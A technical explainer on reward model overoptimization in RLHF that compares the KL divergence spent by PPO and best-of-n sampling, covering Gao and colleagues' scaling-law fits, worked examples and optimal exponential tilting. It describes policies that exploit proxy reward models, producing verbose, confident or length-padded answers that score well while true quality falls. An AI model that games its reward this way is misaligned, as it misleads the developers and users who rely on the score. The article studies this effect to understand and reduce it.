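# Why reinforcement learning spends more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gold reward

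## Best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient training and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that it writes answers people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then use the second model's scores to improve the output, commonly in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers come out more often. Both methods move the output away from what the original model would have written. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is much larger for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling at the same real improvement.

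### Base policy, proxy reward and gold reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities in this way is called a policy. The base policy, π0, is the language model before anyone optimizes it against a reward. It is rarely the raw pretrained model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers written by their labelers, then used the resulting model as the base policy for everything that followed.

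The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single score, r(x, y), instead of next-token probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, then trained the reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The difference between two scores is the predicted log-odds that a labeler prefers the first response, so a difference of 1 means a predicted preference for it about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers shift the scores to put zero at a convenient level.

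Learned scores are used in place of human judgments mostly because human labels are expensive. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors when they built InstructGPT, and their reinforcement learning stage ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. If a method draws a thousand responses to every prompt, somebody would have to read all thousand, whereas a reward model can score them cheaply. Its score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the judgment that people would have given. This score is imperfect even on data similar to the model's training data. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so part of the error comes from human disagreement.

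An optimizer that searches for high reward-model scores also finds responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert's examples, in the *Over Optimization* chapter of his RLHF textbook, are verbose, confident answers that help nobody and rare tokens that a language model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect with human judges. Light optimization improved the summaries, but more of it made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became anticorrelated with human preferences.

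Mapping that curve properly requires measuring the true reward at many points, which is again too expensive with human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or gold, reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and held out the rest for testing. The optimizer used only the proxy score, but the experimenters could measure the gold reward at any point. Because the gold model is itself a GPT-3 reward model, it may share errors with the proxies that people would not, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

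### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n, the simpler method, draws n independent responses to a prompt from the base policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base policy. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used n = 4, 16 and 64 in *WebGPT*, a system that answered questions using a web browser. There is no training run, so the model's weights don't change, but each answer takes n times as much computing to produce.

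Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The first draw was a ramble about mussels, with a proxy score of −0.19 and a gold score of −0.52. Among ten draws, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the reward model picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold. Among 30,000, the winning answer was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The winner's proxy score never falls as n grows, but its gold score on a single question can rise and fall, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

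Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the sampled responses. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, such as doubling them, does not change which response is selected, so it does not change the KL divergence either.

### Policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient training is reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses likelier. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Training runs as a loop, and for a language model one turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

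1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. It gives one number for the whole text and nothing for the individual tokens.
3. A second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from each partial response. Comparing its predictions with the actual outcome yields an estimate, for each token, of how much better or worse than expected things went. This estimate is the advantage.
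4. An inner optimization loop, the last stage of an iteration in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), adjusts the weights so that tokens with positive advantage become likelier and tokens with negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated policy writes a fresh batch, and the cycle repeats.

The word "proximal" refers to the limit that PPO places on policy updates in step 4. For each token, PPO computes the ratio between its probability under the weights being adjusted and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It then clips that ratio to an interval, say 0.8 to 1.2, so that the objective offers no further gain for pushing a token's probability beyond the edge. This limits how far one batch of lucky samples can move the policy. But the clipping doesn't refer to the base policy, so many small updates can add up to a large distance from it. Gao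 and colleagues observe that clipping does indirectly slow the growth of this distance, provided the implementation is well tuned.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute up front (Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model), but each answer then takes only one sample. Nakano and colleagues ran both methods against the same reward model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the unoptimized model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to them 58% of the time. The 64 attempts also gave best-of-n 64 chances to find good web pages, so the gap is weaker evidence about the optimizers than it looks.

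### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Take a response y that the optimized policy π has written. Its density ratio, π(y|x) / π0(y|x), is the number of times likelier it is under π than under the base policy. The KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses that π actually writes:

D(π‖π0) = average, over y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

The logarithm is natural, so KL is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is over π's responses, KL is large when π often produces responses that π0 would almost never produce, and modest when π only stops producing some of π0's responses.

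KL divergence is easy to interpret when we condition the base policy on some event, by drawing responses until one has a certain property. If a fraction p of the base policy's responses have the property, each of them becomes 1/p times as likely, so the log density ratio is −log p for all of them and the KL is also −log p. Discarding half of all responses gives a KL of 0.69 nats, and requiring a property that one response in a thousand has gives 6.9. OpenAI uses this case in a 2022 blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling to explain why KL is a reasonable measure of how much optimization has taken place. On this reading, ten nats is as much selection as requiring a property that one response in 22,000 has.

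For a language model the KL of a response also splits up token by token. The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log density ratio of the whole is a sum of log ratios, one per token. On average, then:

D(π‖π0) = sum over positions t of the expected KL between the two next-token distributions at t

where the expectation is over the partial responses that π itself writes. If a trained model differs from its base by only 0.05 nats at each token, which is a slight change in any one place, a 200-token answer has a KL of 10 nats. A single token can also use up a lot. If the base policy opened an answer with a certain word 1% of the time and the trained policy always does, that word alone accounts for 4.6 nats. Figures for KL here are always per whole response, so a long answer has many more places to accumulate it than a one-line summary does.

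People also use this sum to measure KL in practice. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert describes sampling from the trained policy, adding up the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under the trained model, and subtracting their sum under the reference model. The average over many samples estimates the KL, and a sudden very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

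### The KL penalty

Since the log density ratio is so easy to compute, developers can charge for it during training. Stiennon and colleagues replaced the plain reward with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

so that the policy's average reward falls by β times its KL from the base policy. This is the KL penalty. They wanted it for two reasons: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the responses near the kind of text on which the reward model had trained. Ouyang and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues both applied the same charge token by token, to mitigate overoptimization.

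Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models fixed a target KL and let a controller adjust the KL penalty coefficient β by up to 2% at a time to stay near it. Later work settled on a small constant β. Many recent recipes for reasoning and tool-using models have no penalty, partly because they train on rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to overoptimize than a reward model. Gao and colleagues also set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that studied the penalty itself, so in their main results the only thing restraining the policy is PPO's built-in limit on the size of each policy update.

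### What best-of-n costs

With reinforcement learning nobody knows the KL until they measure it. For best-of-n they can calculate it before drawing a single response:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and Gao and colleagues used it for all their best-of-n results.

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Top share of base responses one could keep for the same KL |
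|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show why in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* by replacing each response with its rank u, the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below it. Under any reward model, the rank of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-n returns the largest of n such ranks. The largest has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ and a single draw has density 1, so the density ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is strictly an upper bound, but it is very close when the base policy seldom writes the same response twice.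 Best-of-64 would therefore have the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, with an excellent reward model as with one that scored responses by a meaningless code, though the second would not raise gold reward.

Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was before. Its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. This is why OpenAI describes the method as suitable only for a small amount of optimization. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that KL.

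Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so the choice between them is not just a matter of computing budgets. Why does the KL differ so much when both methods start from the same base policy and use only the scores of the same reward model?

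## The finding: reinforcement learning needs more KL for the same gold reward

OpenAI had already noticed the gap by April 2022, when it published a blog post on best-of-n sampling and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI cautioned that "not all nats are equal", meaning that two policies equally far from the base policy can have gained different amounts of reward. At small KL, OpenAI wrote, best-of-n gains more reward per nat, but at large KL it needs so many samples that reinforcement learning takes less computation.

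The WebGPT experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning needs more KL, though they weren't designed to measure the gap. On the log-odds scale of WebGPT's reward model, the win rates of 68% for best-of-64 and 58% for reinforcement learning correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32, and best-of-64 used only 3.17 nats. But Nakano and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning model with a KL penalty, and a strong penalty would also produce a small gain, so the win rates alone can't show that reinforcement learning gained less per nat. Drawing the n samples from the reinforcement learning model instead of the base policy gave no significant benefit over plain best-of-n, and they left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluation, though it did help when little compute was available per answer.

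To measure the gap properly, researchers need to run both methods against the same proxy reward model and record gold reward and KL at many levels of optimization.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues did this later in 2022, using their synthetic gold reward model. Their base policies were GPT-3 models trained with two passes over human-written demonstrations, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a comparison of policy sizes. They also trained two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance.

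After the runs had finished, Gao and colleagues put all scores on a common scale. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the base policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation of gold scores. The proxies had learned from labels that recorded only which response the gold model scored higher, even when two scores nearly tied, and training on such labels miscalibrates a proxy's confidence. To correct this, they rescaled each proxy's scores to fit a validation set whose labels did include the gold model's confidence. None of these adjustments changes which response best-of-n picks, and they thought it very unlikely that the adjustments had affected reinforcement learning.

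The best-of-n curve was estimated from one large batch of responses per prompt, without a separate experiment for every n. If N responses are sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the response in position i wins a random group of n whenever it is in the group and the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top response wins three, the next wins two, the third wins one and the bottom wins none. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 gives an unbiased estimate of the gold reward of best-of-2. The same four samples also give estimates for best-of-3 and best-of-4.

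The reinforcement learning runs used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty. The policy's KL from the base policy rises throughout a run, so each run gives a curve of gold reward against KL, from small KL to large.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL, and found that each method follows a simple formula:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

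Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy, and α and β are positive constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

The researchers found these formulas by trial rather than deriving them from a theory, so it matters how well the formulas predict new data. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and it predicted the results well when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning they had no new data, so they fitted the curve to the low-KL part of existing runs and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen those runs when they chose the formula.

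The reinforcement learning formula also fails near d = 0. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which grows without limit as d shrinks, so it predicts that the first small changes to the policy raise gold reward implausibly fast. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at the origin, but this extrapolated much worse to large KL.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so:

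- the peak is at d = α/2β, which is a KL of α²/4β²
- the gold reward there is α²/4β

A caption in the paper's appendix gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so:

- the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is a KL of exp(2α/β − 2)
- the gold reward there is β · exp(α/β − 1)

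Let x be d divided by its value at the peak. As a fraction of its peak, gold reward is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at x = 2, or four times the KL of its peak. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at x = e, about 2.72, or 7.4 times the KL of its peak. So reinforcement learning declines more gradually after its peak, even after accounting for that peak coming at a higher KL. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning is slower than best-of-n at both optimization and overoptimization.

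### How many times more KL

Gao and colleagues described reinforcement learning as far less KL-efficient than best-of-n but did not give a single number for the difference. People often say it is tenfold. In *Lecture 9* of his post-training course, Lambert captions the paper's reinforcement learning plot as having the same shape as the best-of-n plot with "~10x more KL spent". The best-of-n data stop at about 10 nats, so a tenfold difference would put the far end of the reinforcement learning runs at roughly 100 nats.

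One curve can extend ten times as far as another without needing ten times the KL to reach the same gold reward. For a worked example, I chose constants that make reinforcement learning peak slightly higher than best-of-n, at about nine times the KL. These constants are illustrative and are not the paper's fitted values.

 For best-of-n take α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, and for reinforcement learning α = 0.45 and β = 0.15.

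To find the KL at which best-of-n reaches a gold reward of 0.8, solve d(0.8 − 0.16d) = 0.8. This simplifies to d² − 5d + 5 = 0, whose smaller root is d = 1.38, a KL of 1.91 nats. That is about best-of-17. For reinforcement learning the equation is d(0.45 − 0.15 log d) = 0.8, which has no neat solution, but trial and error gives d = 2.62, a KL of 6.85 nats. The same steps at other levels of gold reward give this table:

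| Gold reward | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of reinforcement learning (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.91 | 6.85 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 (best-of-n's peak) | 6.25 | 19.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.11 (reinforcement learning's peak) | never reaches it | 54.6 | none |

Here reinforcement learning needs about three times the KL for the same gold reward, although its gold reward peaks at nearly nine times the KL where best-of-n's does. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.10 instead, reinforcement learning peaks at almost the same height, 1.10, but needs 15.6 nats to reach a gold reward of 0.8, eight times as much as best-of-n. So "ten times" reasonably describes the plots, but the multiple at equal gold reward depends on the fitted constants and the level of gold reward.

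The size of the gap also depends on the unit. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues switched from KL to its square root as the measure of the resource the optimizer uses. A tenfold difference in KL is only a 3.2-fold difference in its square root.

The comparison in the table only works over a limited range. Best-of-n peaks at a gold reward of 1.0, so it can't match reinforcement learning above that at any KL. If we fix the KL at 6.25 nats instead of fixing the gold reward, best-of-n has a gold reward of 1.0 in the example and reinforcement learning has 0.78. But the two curves cross at about 11 nats, and reinforcement learning is ahead beyond that. The formulas give a crossing like this for any positive constants, because the d² term for best-of-n eventually outgrows the d log d term for reinforcement learning. Reaching 11 nats with best-of-n would take about 150,000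 samples per prompt, though, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000. OpenAI limited its claim to small KL budgets, which is consistent with these results.

### Gold reward against proxy reward

The two methods look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. A given rise in proxy reward brings a similar rise in gold reward whichever method produced it. Most of the KL gap therefore arises because reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-n sampling does to raise the proxy reward by the same amount.

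The two methods don't match exactly. Early on, reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, so it needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward. Later, it peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

These differences are informative because best-of-n selects responses by proxy score alone. Among responses to a prompt with the same proxy score, it keeps the base policy's mix, while reinforcement learning can change it. Reinforcement learning's larger early gap suggests that, at a given proxy score, the responses it favours are somewhat worse than those the base policy would have written. Its higher peak suggests that it later finds some better ones. I would treat this as only suggestive, since the plots show averages, and two methods with the same average proxy score can have different spreads of scores around it.

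Gao and colleagues also worked out what the relationship should look like in the simplest case. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise in the proxy reward varies as much as the gold reward does, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. The optimizer selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score, an effect researchers call regressional Goodhart. Under these assumptions, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward, only more slowly. In the experiments it eventually fell, so something else must also have been happening. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected that optimization produces responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from. Their example is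 a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

They had less success describing the proxy score. For both methods it eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, but they found no formula that fitted it well, and their fits consistently underestimated it at high KL. This makes the gap between the methods harder to explain, because most of it arises in the step from KL to proxy score.

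### What makes the gap larger or smaller

As the proxy reward model gets larger, β falls smoothly for both methods, while α stays about the same for reinforcement learning. Because the reinforcement learning peak is at a KL of exp(2α/β − 2), a modest change in β moves it a long way. In the example above, cutting β by a fifth, from 0.15 to 0.12, moves the reinforcement learning peak from 55 nats to about 245, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 9.8. The ratio between the peaks can therefore change several-fold from one reward model to the next, and small errors in a fitted β produce large errors in the predicted reinforcement learning peak. Reinforcement learning does worst after its peak when the proxy is small, and Lambert notes in the caption that the turnover is much harder for small proxies.

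Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little gold reward. Above that, more data improved the gold scores from both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

Policy size had little effect on the KL at which overoptimization set in. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

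Retraining the reward model partway through should narrow the gap, if the reinforcement learning formula holds. Gao and colleagues considered k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels and each covering a distance d/k. Adding up the rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the extra gold reward is βd log k. In the worked example, two rounds instead of one would cut the KL that reinforcement learning needs for a gold reward of 0.8 from 6.85 nats to 2.8, against 1.91 for best-of-n. This is a prediction and not a measurement. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances simply add up. Splitting the run into many short rounds also relies on the formula near zero, where it is least trustworthy, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down there.

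The largest untested factor in these experiments is the choice of PPO settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used the defaults and acknowledged that other settings might produce different trends. They saw visually similar results in the WebGPT environment, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the InstructGPT prompts. However, the two environments came from the same laboratory and used related models.

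### A replication with open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design outside OpenAI. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate. They stopped best-of-n at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps.

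They reproduced the earlier results qualitatively, but their numbers do not give a new estimate of the gap. Most of their PPO runs stayed below a KL of 150, and dividing 150 by 8.4 would suggest a ratio of about 18. The two figures are on different scales, as Coste and colleagues point out. For best-of-n they used the standard formula. For PPO, the usual sampling estimate is noisy and can even come out negative, so they averaged half the square of the log density ratio instead:

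estimate = average, over y drawn from π, of ½ · (log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ))²

The two estimates agree close to the base policy but quickly separate as the policy moves away from it. If every response has a log ratio of 20, the KL is 20 nats but the squared estimate is 200.

We can still put an upper limit on the true KL. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so an estimate of V means the KL is at most √(2V). For V = 150 that is about 17 nats, only twice the 8.4 nats that best-of-n reached. This assumes the estimate squares the log ratio of the whole response, which is the natural reading of the formula. If it instead squares the log ratio of each token and then sums, the limit rises to about 277 nats for answers of up to 256 tokens. The experiment is therefore compatible with a small gap or a very large one.

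Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, then optimized against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, either method eliminated overoptimization. With PPO, both methods reduced it, but eliminating it also took a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, PPO needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. A plausible explanation is that PPO moves far enough from the base policy to find responses that all five proxies overrate, while best-of-n rarely finds them because it only samples from the base policy.

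## The least KL that a reward gain requires

Reinforcement learning needs several times as much KL as best-of-n for the same gold reward. Best-of-n might use unusually little KL, reinforcement learning might use unusually much, or both might use far more than the gain requires. To find out, we need the reward–KL frontier, which is the highest expected reward that any policy can have at each level of KL. A policy's excess KL is the KL it uses beyond the least that its reward gain requires.

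The frontier in this section is for the proxy reward, because both methods optimize that score. Gao and colleagues found that most of the gap between them arises in the step from KL to proxy reward, so knowing the minimum KL is most useful for that step.

### Exponential tilting

The policies on the frontier have a simple form. Multiply the base probability of every response by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

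π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

This is exponential tilting, and a smaller β gives a stronger tilt. If one response scores β higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.72. This β plays the same role as the coefficient of the KL penalty and is unrelated to the fitted β in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

The proof that tilting is the cheapest way to raise reward takes two lines. Let π be any policy. Writing out its KL from the tilted policy gives

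D(π‖π_β) = D(π‖π0) − (average reward of π)/β + log Z

The same equation holds for π_β itself, with zero on the left. If π and π_β have the same average reward, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

D(π‖π0) = D(π_β‖π0) + D(π‖π_β)

KL is never negative, so no policy can match the average reward of π_β with less KL. The equation also shows that a policy's excess KL is exactly its KL from the tilted policy with the same reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimum is unique. It uses the same algebra to show that a policy within the KL budget whose reward is ε below the best has a KL of at most ε/β from the tilted policy.

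Take a prompt with four equally likely responses that score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Tilting with β = 1 gives them probabilities of about 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. The average score rises from 1.5 to 2.49, at a KL of 0.44 nats. Another policy could reach the same average by dropping the two worst responses and choosing about equally between the other two, but its KL would be 0.69 nats. The extra 0.25 nats equals the second policy's KL from the tilted policy.

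The tilted policy is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a perfect optimizer would finish on the frontier. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty. Without one, the objective is highest when the policy always writes the top-scoring response, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy on the frontier during training.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the rewards of the base policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying this distribution by exp(reward/β) shifts its mean to 1/β without changing its standard deviation. The KL between two such distributions whose means differ by m is m²/2, so the highest mean reward at a KL of k is √(2k). Raising the mean reward by one, two or three standard deviations therefore requires at least 0.5, 2 or 4.5 nats.

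If the scores have standard deviation σ, the highest mean gain at a KL divergence of k from the base policy is σ√(2k). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no policy can exceed this gain, however it is trained, if the base policy's scores are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution.

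The next table compares best-of-n with the ceiling. The mean reward of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and its KL comes from the usual formula.

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Mean reward of best-of-n | Highest mean reward at that KL | Least KL for best-of-n's mean reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
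| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 5.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 9.1 |

Best-of-n uses between a tenth and a fifth more KL than the minimum for its reward gain. This is because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas tilting also depends on how far apart they are. The excess is small next to the gap that Gao and colleagues found. If a reinforcement learning policy uses three times the KL of best-of-n for the same proxy reward, it uses more than three times the minimum, and nearly all of the gap would be excess KL on the reinforcement learning side.

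The ceiling σ√(2k) grows in proportion to the square root of the KL, as the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually did. Mroueh takes this resemblance as a sign that the pattern comes from the distribution of scores and not from the training method. That explains the shape of the curve, but a policy with a curve of that shape can still be inefficient. If its proxy score is half the ceiling at every KL, it needs four times the minimum KL to reach any given reward.

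### Best-of-n by other measures

A reward model is trained on comparisons, which indicate which response is better but don't fix the scale of the score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) therefore replaces average reward with the win rate, the probability that a response from the optimized policy scores above one from the base policy. A response's chance of winning is its rank, meaning the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below it, so this is the same problem as before with rank as the reward. The optimal policy multiplies each base probability by exp(c · rank) for some positive c, then renormalizes.

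Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), which is close to the highest possible for its KL. At the KL of best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, and best-of-2 has 66.7%. Gui and colleagues report that this gap of just under one percentage point is the largest, though they read it off the two computed curves and did not prove a bound. At n = 16, the highest possible win rate is 94.13%, and best-of-n has 94.12%. Best-of-n is much closer to optimal here than in the normal case, partly because win rate and best-of-n selection both depend only on which reward is higher, not by how much.

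The formula for best-of-n's KL is only an upper bound, and it can be very loose. Beirami and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1, with equal probability. If the reward model prefers 1, best-of-n's true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. They show that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For prompts with short, predictable answers, the formula overstates best-of-n's KL and therefore understates the gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

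Yang and colleagues also compared best-of-n directly with the tilted policy for long responses, assuming that a model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with n = exp(Δ) samples, where Δ is the KL budget, and the tilted policy have asymptotically equal expected rewards as responses get longer. In their example, a model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of three, and best-of-3 has almost the same average token frequencies as the tilted policy.

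Language models choose each token based on the ones before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to Markov sources, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring steps. It proves that the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by the length of the response, goes to zero. The total KL between them could still be a nat or more. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples.

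Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that the two policies coincide exactly when the scores have a ceiling and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution with a particular scale. This is because best-of-n has density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, which makes it a tilt by a reward proportional to log u. Any other reward distribution leaves some gap. Mroueh bounds that gap for finite n when rewards are bounded, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. For uniformly distributed scores, it is larger than the whole KL budget.

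Randomizing n brings sampling even closer to the frontier. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduced Best-of-Poisson in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and uses the result as n. For uniformly distributed rewards, they calculated that its KL is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted policy with the same reward. Best-of-2 is about 0.02 nats above it. They wanted a stand-in for the tilted policy because sampling from it directly is impractical, since choosing even one token requires adding up the weights of every possible continuation.

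*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). As the temperature β rises, the method moves from ordinary best-of-n to plain sampling from the base policy. At a fixed β, it approaches the tilted policy as n grows. So several practical sampling methods can get near the frontier, but they all require drawing many responses for each answer. A model trained to copy best-of-n would draw only one, though training has its own drawbacks.

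### Splitting KL by score

Where, then, could a policy's excess KL come from? We can separate two parts by writing a response in two steps: first choose its proxy score, then choose among the responses with that score. The probability of the response is the product of the two choices, so its log density ratio is a sum, and averaging gives

D(π‖π0) = KL between the two distributions of proxy scores + average KL among responses with the same score

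The average in the last term is over the scores that π produces. We call the two parts the score term and the within-score term. The identity holds for each prompt, and therefore also on average over prompts.

Best-of-n keeps the base policy's mix of responses at each score, so its within-score term is zero. The same is true of tilting, because it multiplies each response's probability by a number that depends only on its score. In his proofs, Mroueh explicitly assumes this property of best-of-n by requiring that the same random procedure for turning a score into a response work for both the base policy and best-of-n.

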